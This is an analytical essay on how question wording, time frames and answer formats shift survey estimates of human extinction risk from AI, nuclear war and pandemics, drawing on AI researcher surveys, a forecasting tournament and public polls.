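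The gap is also easy to misreport. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 69 years as an example of a framing effect, but defines HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a definition from an older survey by other researchers. That goal is much easier, so if AI Impacts had used that definition, a later date for full automation would need no special explanation.

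### When the event may never happen

Most people who forecast HLMI expect it to arrive eventually, but many who forecast human extinction think it will probably not happen in any period they can imagine. This makes it hard for them to answer questions that fix a probability and ask for a date.

Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of extinction ever happening is 1%. If a researcher asks when the chance will reach 10%, she has no date to give, because she thinks it never will. She can leave the box empty, write an absurdly large number, or make up a date. If the researcher then drops the empty boxes, he removes the least worried people from his sample, and the remaining answers make extinction look closer than the whole group thinks it is.

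Fitting gamma curves to answers about extinction would make the problem worse, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. The curves would imply that every respondent believes extinction is certain in the long run. The same assumption is tolerable for HLMI, though it misrepresents anyone who thinks machines will never reach that level. For extinction, researchers would need a curve that can level off below 100% and a "never" option for respondents.

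A fixed-year question avoids this difficulty. Our respondent might think that each 50-year period carries half of the remaining risk, perhaps because humanity will settle other planets or learn to handle its technology. She would answer 0.5% for the next 50 years and 0.75% for the next 100, and her answers would never exceed 1%.

Now take someone who believes in a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of extinction is the same every year for as long as humanity lasts. If the yearly chance is h, humanity survives T years with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of extinction within T years is therefore

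P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

and the time until the chance reaches P is

T = log(1 − P) / log(1 − h).

With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the formulas give these answers.

| Fixed-year question | Answer | Fixed-probability question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 1.0% | Years until a 1% chance | 10 |
| Chance within 20 years | 2.0% | Years until a 10% chance | 105 |
| Chance within 50 years | 4.9% | Years until a 50% chance | 693 |
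| Chance within 100 years | 9.5% | Years until a 90% chance | 2,301 |

All eight answers express the same belief, but hardly anyone could produce them by intuition. The fixed-year answers look like ordinary survey responses, but the fixed-probability answers include spans as long as recorded history, and few people have opinions about the year 4300. Someone who finds 693 years ridiculous and writes 200 for the 50% point unintentionally raises her implied yearly risk from 0.1% to about 0.35%.

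If the effect were the same size as for HLMI, a fixed-probability question would halve the time in which people expect a 10% chance of extinction, from 105 years to about 52. By the same formulas, the implied yearly risk would double to 0.2%. That is a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude, far less than the 5.9 in the public's extinction survey. But AI researchers have thought about HLMI and mostly expect it, and the effect could be much larger for an event that many people can't date at all.

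Neither AI Impacts nor the Forecasting Research Institute, in the XPT, compared the two formats by giving each version of a catastrophe question to a comparable group. AI Impacts used both formats only for questions about when AI will reach a milestone. One of its extinction questions has a 100-year limit, and AI Impacts reasons in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a 5% chance within a century presumably means at least a 5% chance over all time. In the XPT, participants estimated the probability of each catastrophe by fixed dates.

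The missing experiment would be simple to run. People would be randomly assigned to two groups. The fixed-year group would give the chance of extinction by 2050 and by 2100. The fixed-probability group would name the year by which the chance reaches 0.1%, 1% and 10%, or tick "never". Researchers could then compare the groups without drawing curves, as with the retail salesperson. If 40% of the fixed-year group put the risk by 2100 at 1% or more, about 40% of the fixed-probability group should say that it reaches 1% by 2100 or earlier. Respondents might treat the probabilities on the form as clues, so a second fixed-probability group should see a lower set, such as 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%.

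### The same risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100

Even without that experiment, the XPT's fixed-year questions show whether forecasters take the date into account, because the same people answered for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Dividing a small probability by the number of years in the period closely approximates the average yearly risk, which would be the same for all three dates if forecasters believed the hazard was constant. The table gives the median estimate for each date, with the average yearly risk in brackets, counting 8, 28 and 78 years from the end of 2022.

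| Group and cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, AI | 0.02% (1 in 40,000) | 1.1% (1 in 2,500) | 3% (1 in 2,600) |
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.0001% (1 in 8 million) | 0.03% (1 in 93,000) | 0.38% (1 in 20,000) |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 0.001% (1 in 800,000) | 0.01% (1 in 280,000) | 0.074% (1 in 105,000) |
| Public, nuclear war | 1% (1 in 800) | 1% (1 in 2,800) | 2% (1 in 3,900) |

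The AI specialists' yearly risk rises about sixteenfold between the first two dates and then stays level. This makes sense if they thought AI capable of killing everyone was unlikely to exist by 2030 but fairly likely to exist by 2050. The superforecasters' yearly risk from AI keeps rising, and their yearly risk over the full period is nearly 400 times their yearly risk up to 2030. They seem to have expected dangerous AI later than the specialists did, if at all.

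The superforecasters' answers on nuclear war are harder to explain this way, because nuclear weapons already exist. The average yearly risk these answers imply is still almost eight times as high up to 2100 as it is up to 2030. The superforecasters may have thought that today's arsenals are too small to kill everyone and that future ones might not be. Or they may have felt that extinction within eight years called for a tiny number and chosen 0.001% because it looked tiny.

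The ranking of risks also depends on the date. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it by 2100.

Members of the public barely changed their estimates for nuclear war when the date changed. Their median estimate only doubled between 2030 and 2100, although the period up to 2100 is almost ten times as long. A constant hazard that gives 1% by 2030 would give about 9% by 2100. Taken literally, the medians also imply no risk between 2031 and 2050, though they come from separate questions, so no single respondent need have believed this. A person who thought the next few years were exceptionally dangerous could defend such answers. It seems more likely that many people wrote 1% to express a general sense that nuclear extinction was unlikely, whatever the date.

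If so, a researcher who wants a yearly figure can largely determine the result by choosing the date. Asking the public only about 2030 gives a yearly risk of 1 in 800, and asking only about 2100 gives 1 in 3,900, nearly a fivefold difference. Asking for the date when the risk reaches a fixed probability wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who gives 1% for both 2030 and 2050 could name any year between them as the date when the risk reaches 1% without contradicting those answers.

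## How wording changes AI researchers' answers about extinction

The AI Impacts surveys also asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The researchers always answered in percentages, but AI Impacts described the event in four ways. One description covered only some of the ways AI could cause the disaster, yet the median answer was higher for it than for the description that covered them all.

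### Four questions about one kind of disaster

Everyone who took the survey was asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: extremely good (e.g. fast-growing human flourishing), mostly good, roughly neutral, mostly bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

At the end of the survey, each person also got one of three direct questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the broad version, the cause was "future AI advances". In the narrow version, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the broad version. Grace and colleagues report the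 results for 2022 and 2023.

| Question | People, 2022 | Mean | Median | People, 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 559 | 14% | 5% | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Broad | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Narrow | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Hundred-year | not asked | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the broad question in the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Across all three direct questions, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

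Unlike the narrow answers, the hundred-year answers are consistent with the broad ones. Adding a deadline can't make an event more likely, and in 2023 the mean hundred-year answer was lower than the mean broad answer.

### A part that looks bigger than the whole

Human extinction caused by AI advances (the broad event) includes extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI (the narrow event). It also includes extinction caused by AI that humans still control. For example, someone could use an AI system to design a pathogen, or two governments could fight a war with autonomous weapons that work as intended. It is therefore incoherent to give the narrow event a higher probability than the broad one. A person who gave 5% to the broad event and 10% to the narrow one would have to give minus 5% to extinction caused by AI that humans still control.

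Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so the contradiction is between two groups. Because respondents were assigned at random, the results still allow a conclusion about individuals. Grace and colleagues report that 51% of the narrow group gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% of the broad group. If every researcher would have given the narrow event no more than the broad one, the narrow group's share could be higher only by chance. If chance doesn't explain the difference, at least four researchers in a hundred would have answered below 10% to the broad question but 10% or more to the narrow one. The other 96 could all be consistent, or many more could be inconsistent in ways that these totals don't reveal.

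The anomaly also weakens an argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. All three direct questions had medians of at least 5%, and the FAQ infers that the whole group puts the broad risk at 5% or more, since a part can't be more likely than the whole. By the same reasoning, the narrow question's median of 10% in 2023 implies a median of at least 10% for the broad risk, but the people who were asked about the broad risk gave a median of 5%. The FAQ's "at least 5%" is still true of the 2023 answers, because the broad question's own median was 5%.

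### How a median doubles

Most people answer questions like these in round numbers. If hardly anyone writes 6%, 7% or 8%, the median stays at 5% until half the group answers 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, the share answering 10% or more was three percentage points below half in the broad group and just over half in the narrow group, so a small difference in that share made the narrow group's median twice as high.

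The difference in shares could be due to chance. If both wordings had the same effect, groups of 1,321 and 661 people would still differ by about four points roughly one time in fifteen.

The means give stronger evidence that the wording mattered. The narrow group's mean was 4.8 points higher in 2022 and 3.2 points higher in 2023, with standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference between the groups) of about 2.7 and 1.2 points. Chance would produce a combined gap this large less than once in 200 times. But the means also make the effect look smaller, because the narrow wording raised them by a factor of only 1.3 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2023, or about 0.1 orders of magnitude (a doubling is 0.3).

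The extra probability seems to have come mostly from people who were already fairly worried. In both years the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the broad question and 29 for the narrow one. Ranges of 1% to 20% and 1% to 30% would fit those figures.

The same kind of jump happened between the last two surveys. The median for the broad question doubled from 5% to 10%, but its mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the three direct questions are pooled, the share of people who gave 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. Reporting that AI researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled would be correct about the median but would overstate how much opinion changed. The pooled results mix the narrow question with the hundred-year one, so they can't show whether naming loss of control still raises the answers.

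According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. For someone who uses the number that way, choosing between 5% and 10% is more like choosing between two phrases than two measurements, so a slight change in the question could change the answer.

### What naming a cause does

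Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers one explanation for the anomaly. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If s(A) is the support for the description in question and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then

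judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "AI advances cause extinction" has a support of 1 and "they don't" has a support of 19. The judged probability is then 1/20, or 5%. The broad question doesn't specify how the disaster would happen, so respondents have to think of a way themselves. The narrow question includes one they know from films and news stories. If this raises the support for extinction to 2.1 and the alternative stays at 19, the judged probability rises to about 10%.

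This is plausible, but the survey result goes beyond what support theory usually explains. The theory's best-known prediction is that the probabilities of an event's parts, judged separately, will add up to more than the probability of the whole. This is the danger Karger and colleagues see in splitting an unlikely event into cases. In the AI Impacts surveys, one part alone got a higher probability than the whole. Support theory allows this, because a vague description can have less support than a specific one, but it doesn't predict it here.

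The researchers may also have understood the narrow question differently from how AI Impacts intended. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like a settled fact, as "human inability to breathe underwater" does. A respondent who reads it that way will estimate how likely extinction is if humans can't control AI. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance of losing control, a 12% chance of extinction or disempowerment if that happens, and a 2% chance of the same outcome by other routes. Her answer to the broad question is 5% (25% × 12% + 2%). Her answer to the narrow question should be 3% (25% × 12%), but on her reading it is 12%. Her narrow answer is then higher than her broad one, even though her beliefs are consistent.

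The words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" create another ambiguity. Humans who can't control powerful AI systems are already partly disempowered, so the narrow question may make people think of disempowerment where the broad one makes them think of death. The AI Impacts FAQ says that the two ideas may bring different causes to mind. It adds that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that it's unclear how much of their probability was for extinction itself.

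Rewording the questions would test these explanations. Asking for the chance "that humans will lose control of AI and that this will cause extinction" would remove the conditional reading, and dropping disempowerment from both questions would remove the ambiguity about the outcome. If the narrow question still got higher answers after both changes, support theory would be the better explanation. Support theory also predicts that the broad question would get higher answers if it listed loss of control, misuse and war as possible causes.

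### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The format of the question about the long-run effects of HLMI may also distort answers, because it asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich described how people tend to start by giving equal probability to each possibility that a question brings to mind, and then adjust too little. A respondent might start with 20% for each outcome. If she believes the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 1%, she may lower her answer only to 5%.

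A direct question about extinction should pull estimates upwards more than the five boxes do. It has only two possible outcomes, extinction or no extinction, so an even split would give extinction 50%, compared with 20% across five boxes.

The 2023 means fit this prediction. Respondents gave the "extremely bad" box 9% on average, but their answers to the broad direct question averaged 16.2%. The first figure should, if anything, be higher, because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents were also asked to assume HLMI exists when answering the question about outcomes, while the direct question had no such condition. A respondent could defend a higher answer to the direct question by arguing that less capable AI might kill everyone first, or that disempowerment isn't extremely bad, but neither view seems common enough to explain the gap.

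A simple model shows how strong the pull would have to be. Assume that each answer is a weighted average of the equal share and the person's real belief, and that both questions are about the same event. If w is the weight on the equal share and b is the belief, then

w × 50% + (1 − w) × b = 16.2%

w × 20% + (1 − w) × b = 9%.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w × 30% = 7.2%, so w is 0.24 and b is about 5.5%. On this model, equal shares get about a quarter of the weight in each answer, and the average researcher's underlying estimate is about 5.5%.

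The 2022 results don't fit this explanation. The means were 15.7% and 14%, which imply a weight of only about 0.06 and a belief of 13.6%. A general habit of mind shouldn't become four times as strong in a year, and the researchers' real estimate is unlikely to have fallen by more than half while their answers to the direct questions hardly changed. Something else must have lowered the "extremely bad" answers between the two surveys, but we can't tell what from the results.

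Equal shares of 20% don't seem to dominate individual answers either. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) shows each respondent's division of the 100% as a separate column, sorted by the share given to the worst outcome. The median for that outcome was 5%, a quarter of an equal share. In a 2019 survey that used much the same five outcomes, Grace and colleagues report medians from 27% for "on balance good" down to 2% for "extremely bad". In 2023, 36% of respondents gave zero to at least one of the two extreme outcomes, which would be a large adjustment if they had started from 20%.

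Other features of the survey could also explain why the direct questions got higher answers in 2023. Respondents reached them at the end, after spending some time thinking about what AI might do. The boxes also showed respondents good outcomes, and they had to assign some probability to human flourishing before deciding how much was left for disaster. AI Impacts could isolate the effect of the boxes by varying their number. If respondents tend to spread probability evenly across boxes, splitting "extremely bad" into extinction and other extremely bad outcomes would make the two new boxes add up to more than the old one.

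### Higher numbers from other groups

Two surveys in 2026 used similar wordings and got much higher medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk. He and Kestin used the broad AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also replaced the empty answer box with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer beforehand was the 40% to 60% range.

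The added assumption changes the question, because AI may be more dangerous if nobody restrains the companies, but it can explain only a limited difference between the answers. Someone who puts the risk at 5% overall and at 50% if the companies are unimpeded must think there is at most a 10% chance that they will be unimpeded, since 10% × 50% already equals 5%. If she instead thinks that chance is 50%, and still puts the overall risk at 5%, her estimate of the risk from unimpeded companies can't coherently exceed 10%.

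The ranges may have raised the answers too. The middle option was 40% to 60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", so anyone who chose it because she had no idea gave an answer ten times the AI researchers' median. The lowest option was zero to 5%, which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5% when they calculated averages, so someone who thought the chance was one in a million was counted as saying 1 in 40.

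Answer ranges can also exaggerate changes, much as round numbers do. After the event, the median moved up one range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 answers published with permission had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and ranged from 5% to 95%. The closest AI Impacts question, the hundred-year version, had a median answer of 5% in 2023.

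The wordings differ in ways that should push the answers in opposite directions. The question at the meeting covered a broader event because it left out the word "severe" and didn't mention AI, so nuclear war and pandemics also counted. But its deadline was about 75 years away instead of 100, which makes the event narrower. Attendees also had different ideas of disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

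None of this shows how much the wording contributed, because the people were different too. People who attend a weekday evening talk about AI killing everyone probably took the idea seriously beforehand, and people who work full-time on existential risk have mostly decided that the risk is large. If the AI researchers had answered the Harvard question, their median might have been 5%, 50% or anything in between. Kestin and Soares list self-selection, the different populations, the added assumption, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress as possible reasons for the gap, but their data can't separate these.

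*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the broad AI Impacts question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Their typical answer was about 10%, twice the researchers' median in 2023. Their training text may well have included the published survey results, so their answers aren't independent evidence about the risk. But they do show that estimates can double when only the respondents change, which is a reason not to attribute the much larger gaps between AI researchers and the two 2026 groups to wording.

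### Does a factor of two matter?

One objection is that wording hardly matters when the researchers disagree so much with each other. If the middle half of the answers to the broad question ran from 1% to 20%, the highest of them was 20 times the lowest, while 10% is only twice 5%. People who have worked inside AI companies also disagree widely. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin flip. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Rewording the question wouldn't bring either of them close to a colleague who says 0.1%.

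The objection is right for anyone deciding which researcher to believe. It is weaker for anyone quoting the group's average, because surveying more people reduces the error from individual differences but not the effect of the wording. With 1,321 people, the standard error of the mean for the broad question was about 0.6 percentage points. The narrow wording raised the mean by 3.2 points, about five times that standard error.

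Every one of these questions asked for a percentage, so the factor of two shows only how much answers vary within that format. The public's median for extinction was also 5% until the Forecasting Research Institute switched to the 1-in-X format with examples, when it fell to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts hasn't tried that format on AI researchers.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the researchers probably do mean something like 5%. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels that she should enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how she would get to 5%. This is a good argument that rounding doesn't explain the answers, but she could still start with a feeling of "unlikely" and write 5% because that number seems to fit the feeling.

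Grace also points to the many respondents who gave higher answers. If 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? She argues that it would be strange if all these people meant tiny chances. But half the public sample also gave 5% or more the first time, and the sample's median still fell sharply, which her argument would have ruled out.

Grace's last argument is that if reflection and a few examples of rare events led people to much lower numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should already have lowered theirs. Instead, they gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than the other researchers'. This is weak evidence that researchers' answers are steadier than the public's, because worry about AI is itself a reason to think about it, and someone who reads a lot about AI risk will come across many estimates of 5%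 or 10% and few statistics about lightning. She adds that the 1-in-X effect has been observed only once, and that even if it turned out to be common, the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

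## Whether AI estimates move more than nuclear or pandemic estimates

AI Impacts tested its wordings only on questions about AI, so its results can't show whether AI estimates depend on wording more than estimates for other dangers do. If a question format lowered the AI estimate much more than the nuclear one, people who use the estimates to set priorities would rank AI lower among the risks.

### A test with several causes

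Researchers could settle the question by asking the same people about several causes of extinction in two formats, then comparing how many orders of magnitude each estimate moves. Suppose a respondent gives AI and nuclear war a 2% chance each of causing extinction. In the 1-in-X format, she gives AI 1 in 50,000 and nuclear war 1 in 5,000. Her AI estimate has fallen by 3 orders of magnitude and her nuclear estimate by 2, so her AI estimate is more sensitive to the format.

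She has also gone from thinking the two risks are equal to thinking that AI is a tenth as dangerous as nuclear war. These are the same result. If A is her estimate for AI, N is her estimate for nuclear war, and the small numbers mark the two formats, then

log₁₀(A₁/A₂) − log₁₀(N₁/N₂) = log₁₀(A₁/N₁) − log₁₀(A₂/N₂).

The left side is the difference in sensitivity, and the right side is the change in the ratio of AI to nuclear war. Researchers can therefore ask each person in only one format, assigned at random, calculate each person's ratio, and compare the typical ratio in the two groups. If the ratios vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, splitting a sample of 912 in half would give a standard error of roughly 0.1 orders of magnitude, small enough to detect a twofold difference.

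The test also needs causes whose estimates start at about the same level. Several people in the institute's follow-up survey chose the lowest number on the list. If all superforecasters did this with a list whose lowest number was 1 in 10 million, their median for extinction through AI would fall from 0.38% by 4.6 orders of magnitude, and their median for nuclear war would fall from 0.074% by 3.9. The AI estimate would look more sensitive to format only because it started higher. The institute's public sample avoids this problem because its medians for AI and nuclear war were both 2% by 2100.

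### What the public's answers imply

When the public switched to the 1-in-X format with examples, the median estimate for extinction from AI fell by 5.8 orders of magnitude, slightly less than the 5.9 for extinction from all causes.

The comparison between AI and all causes is weaker than it looks, because the all-cause total includes extinction through AI. A direct comparison would need 1-in-X medians for nuclear war and pathogens, but Karger gave figures to 80,000 Hours only for AI and for all causes.

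The nuclear estimate still has an upper limit, because a consistent person can't think extinction from nuclear war more likely than extinction from any cause. If everyone in the sample were consistent, the median for nuclear war in the second format could be no higher than the median for all causes, which was 1 in 15 million. Starting from 2%, the nuclear estimate would have to fall by a factor of at least 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. The AI estimate could then have moved at most 0.3 orders of magnitude further than the nuclear one, a factor of two.

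Respondents may not have been that consistent. AI researchers gave a higher median to extinction through loss of control than to the broader event that includes it. But for AI estimates to be an order of magnitude more sensitive than nuclear estimates, the public's median for extinction from nuclear war would have to be about 1 in 3 million. That is five times its median for extinction from all causes combined, and many people would have to contradict themselves to produce it.

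### Why AI might be different

One reason to expect AI estimates to move more is that there are no past cases to base them on. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, calls AI an extreme version of the reference class problem, the difficulty of choosing which past cases to base a probability on. For nuclear war, a forecaster can count the years since 1945 and the crises that nearly led to one. For pandemics, she has centuries of outbreaks. For an AI system that escapes human control, she might look at the record of new technologies or at what happened to animals when humans arrived, and these would give her very different numbers. Mandel observes that the arguments on both sides rely heavily on loose analogies. A forecaster with no cases to count has to rely more on the question itself, just as the Oregon students relied most on the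 starting figure for the rarest causes of death.

AI questions also tend to have vaguer outcomes, since many include disempowerment as well as extinction. Karger told 80,000 Hours about a later Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' estimate was therefore 300 times as high on the broader question, while the concerned group's was 1.6 times as high.

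The sceptics were asked different questions, so they had good reason to give different answers. But when people have to guess how bad an outcome must be to count, or how soon it must happen, a sceptic's answer could change a lot even if her beliefs stay the same.

People also disagree about how AI could cause a disaster. Some imagine an AI system pursuing its own aims, others imagine a terrorist using one to design a pathogen, and others can't think of any plausible route. Wording that brings one of these routes to mind may change the answer, as the phrase about losing control seems to have done for some AI researchers.

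AI forecasts have also moved more with the news. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks forecasters what the cause would be if a global catastrophe happened. According to Mandel, they gave AI a 20% to 30% chance for three years up to September 2022, and 30% to 50% from then until July 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Their answers about nuclear war changed much less, despite the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT was evidence about the pace of AI, and a sensible forecaster should have responded to it, so the larger shift doesn't show that AI estimates are also more sensitive to question format.

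### Why it might not be

Forecasters have no example of nuclear war or a pandemic causing human extinction, just as they have none for AI. Past crises and outbreaks help them judge how often such disasters start, but not whether one would kill nearly everybody. Karger and colleagues describe slow feedback and a shortage of good short-term proxies as problems for forecasting existential risk in general, not just risk from AI.

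Forecasters also disagree about how nuclear war could lead to extinction. Williams reports that XPT experts and superforecasters both gave around a 6% chance that world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within a three-year period by 2100. Most thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, but they disagreed about how much damage it would do. No past cases show whether anyone would survive such a famine.

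If the number scale causes the effect, the type of disaster shouldn't matter. Someone who means "very unlikely" would write 2% for both AI and nuclear war on one scale and 1 in 10 million for both on the other. Karger mentioned that people's beliefs about different risks in the XPT were correlated, which he thinks may reflect how fragile or resilient they believe the world to be. But the same correlation would appear if each person had a favourite number for "very unlikely" and used it for every risk.

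The XPT medians also show that estimates can differ a lot while their ratio stays about the same. Mandel points out that superforecasters put the risk of extinction through AI at just over five times the risk from nuclear war (0.38% and 0.074%), and so did the specialists in each field (3% and 0.55%). The specialists' estimates were seven or eight times higher for both risks. A change of format might also raise or lower every estimate in proportion, but this is only an analogy, since the XPT figures compare groups of people rather than formats.

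Familiarity with the question could even make AI estimates steadier than the others. Karger says journalists now commonly ask people for their probability that AI will cause extinction. Someone who has answered that question before can convert their earlier number to the new format, but they have probably never had to give one for nuclear war.

### Extinction compared with catastrophe

Asking about both extinction and smaller catastrophes would help separate these arguments. The XPT's 10% death toll for a catastrophe is still extreme, but past wars and pandemics that killed tens of millions of people give forecasters a basis for an estimate, while AI has no such record. The arguments therefore lead to different predictions for two causes whose estimates start at the same percentage.

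| Source of the sensitivity | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | AI and other causes move about equally | AI moves more |
| The number scale | AI and other causes move equally | AI and other causes move equally |
| A vague outcome | No extra movement for AI if the question counts deaths | No extra movement for AI if the question counts deaths |

The public's figures of 5.8 and 5.9 orders of magnitude are for extinction, where none of the three arguments gives much reason to expect AI estimates to move more. The figures are good evidence against the idea that AI extinction estimates are uniquely sensitive to question format, but they provide little evidence about AI catastrophes, where the lack of past cases should matter most. The public's catastrophe estimates also fell sharply in the second survey, and a breakdown by cause would be more useful than the extinction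 figures.

The percentages that superforecasters gave in the XPT show a different contrast between the causes.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| AI | 2% | 0.38% | about 5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |

The low ratio for AI might come from people expressing a general worry about AI without paying much attention to the death toll. The superforecasters could also have had a good reason for it, since a hostile AI system might seek out people on remote islands, which a virus can't do. Because the two columns describe different events, the ratios can't show a format effect in either case. The pathogen figures also need care, because Grilo notes that the main tournament left out questions about extinction through pathogens. The funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous knowledge (an information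 hazard).

### Polls that rank the risks differently

Public polls seem to offer stronger evidence that question format affects where AI ranks. AI tied with nuclear war in the institute's survey, but nuclear war was far ahead in other polls.

| Survey | What people did | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Gave a percentage chance by 2100 (median) | 2% | – | 2% |
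| YouGov, US, 2023 | Called extinction "somewhat" or "very" likely | 70% | – | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Picked the single most likely cause | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three causes from a list | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Named three causes without a list | 42% | 37% | 9% |

Only the first row contains probabilities. The others show the share of people who gave a particular answer, which can differ greatly between two risks that people consider almost equal. If a hundred people all put nuclear war at 3% and AI at 2%, all of them will choose nuclear war when they can pick only one cause. In Rethink Priorities' poll of 2,444 American adults, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, but this doesn't mean that Americans considered nuclear war ten times as likely to end humanity.

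YouGov's American poll asked 1,000 adults about nine threats. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* reports that 46% were concerned about extinction through AI, close to the 44% who called it at least somewhat likely. Words like "somewhat likely" make it hard to tell how far apart the risks are. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that people distinguished low probabilities from high ones better when given numbers than when given words. The experiment tested how people interpret experts' probabilities, but if the same is true of poll answers, a verbal scale would make nuclear war and AI look more alike than respondents think they are.

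The verbal question also had no deadline. In the same poll, 34% thought human extinction was at least somewhat likely within 100 years, less than half the share who said so about nuclear war with no time limit. Some people may expect a nuclear war in the distant future. Others may instead have judged how deadly a nuclear war would be if it happened.

The two American polls from 2023 make the fairest comparison, because YouGov and Rethink Priorities both surveyed American adults in April and neither set a deadline when comparing causes. In both polls, nuclear war ranked first and AI ranked below asteroid impacts. Switching from rating each threat to picking one changed the size of the gap but not the order. The tie appears only in the institute's survey, which used percentages but also sampled college graduates, took place earlier and set a deadline of 2100.

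The deadline probably doesn't explain the tie between AI and nuclear war. The same graduates gave nuclear war a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2030 and AI a 0.001% chance, so the AI estimate caught up with the nuclear one only when the deadline was later. Removing the deadline should have raised the AI estimate even more relative to the nuclear one, unless people assume a question with no date is about the near future.

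The timing doesn't explain it either, because more people had heard of the danger from AI by 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports four surveys that used open questions to measure awareness of AI as an existential risk. The share who were aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which had 300 participants. The post describes this as a rough measure, but such a rise should have improved AI's position in the later polls.

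The percentage format alone could produce a tie between AI and nuclear war if people round any small chance to 1% or 2%, since risks they regard quite differently would then get the same number. But differences between samples can be large too. In another Rethink Priorities poll, the median American put extinction through AI by 2100 at 15%, which is 0.9 orders of magnitude above the graduates' 2%, although both groups answered in percentages. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* recommends showing the whole distribution of answers instead of a single figure. That would help here, because two medians of 2% don't show whether the rest of the answers about AI and nuclear war were also similar.

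The British polls provide the best hint that AI is more sensitive to question format. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults to name three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. Without a list to choose from, 9% named AI, while 17% had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. Nuclear weapons rose less in proportion, from 42% without a list to 55% with one. Pandemics fell from 37% to 29%, and climate change from 58% to 38%. Most people named all three causes in the open question, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average, so AI was chosen more often from the list even though people made fewer choices.

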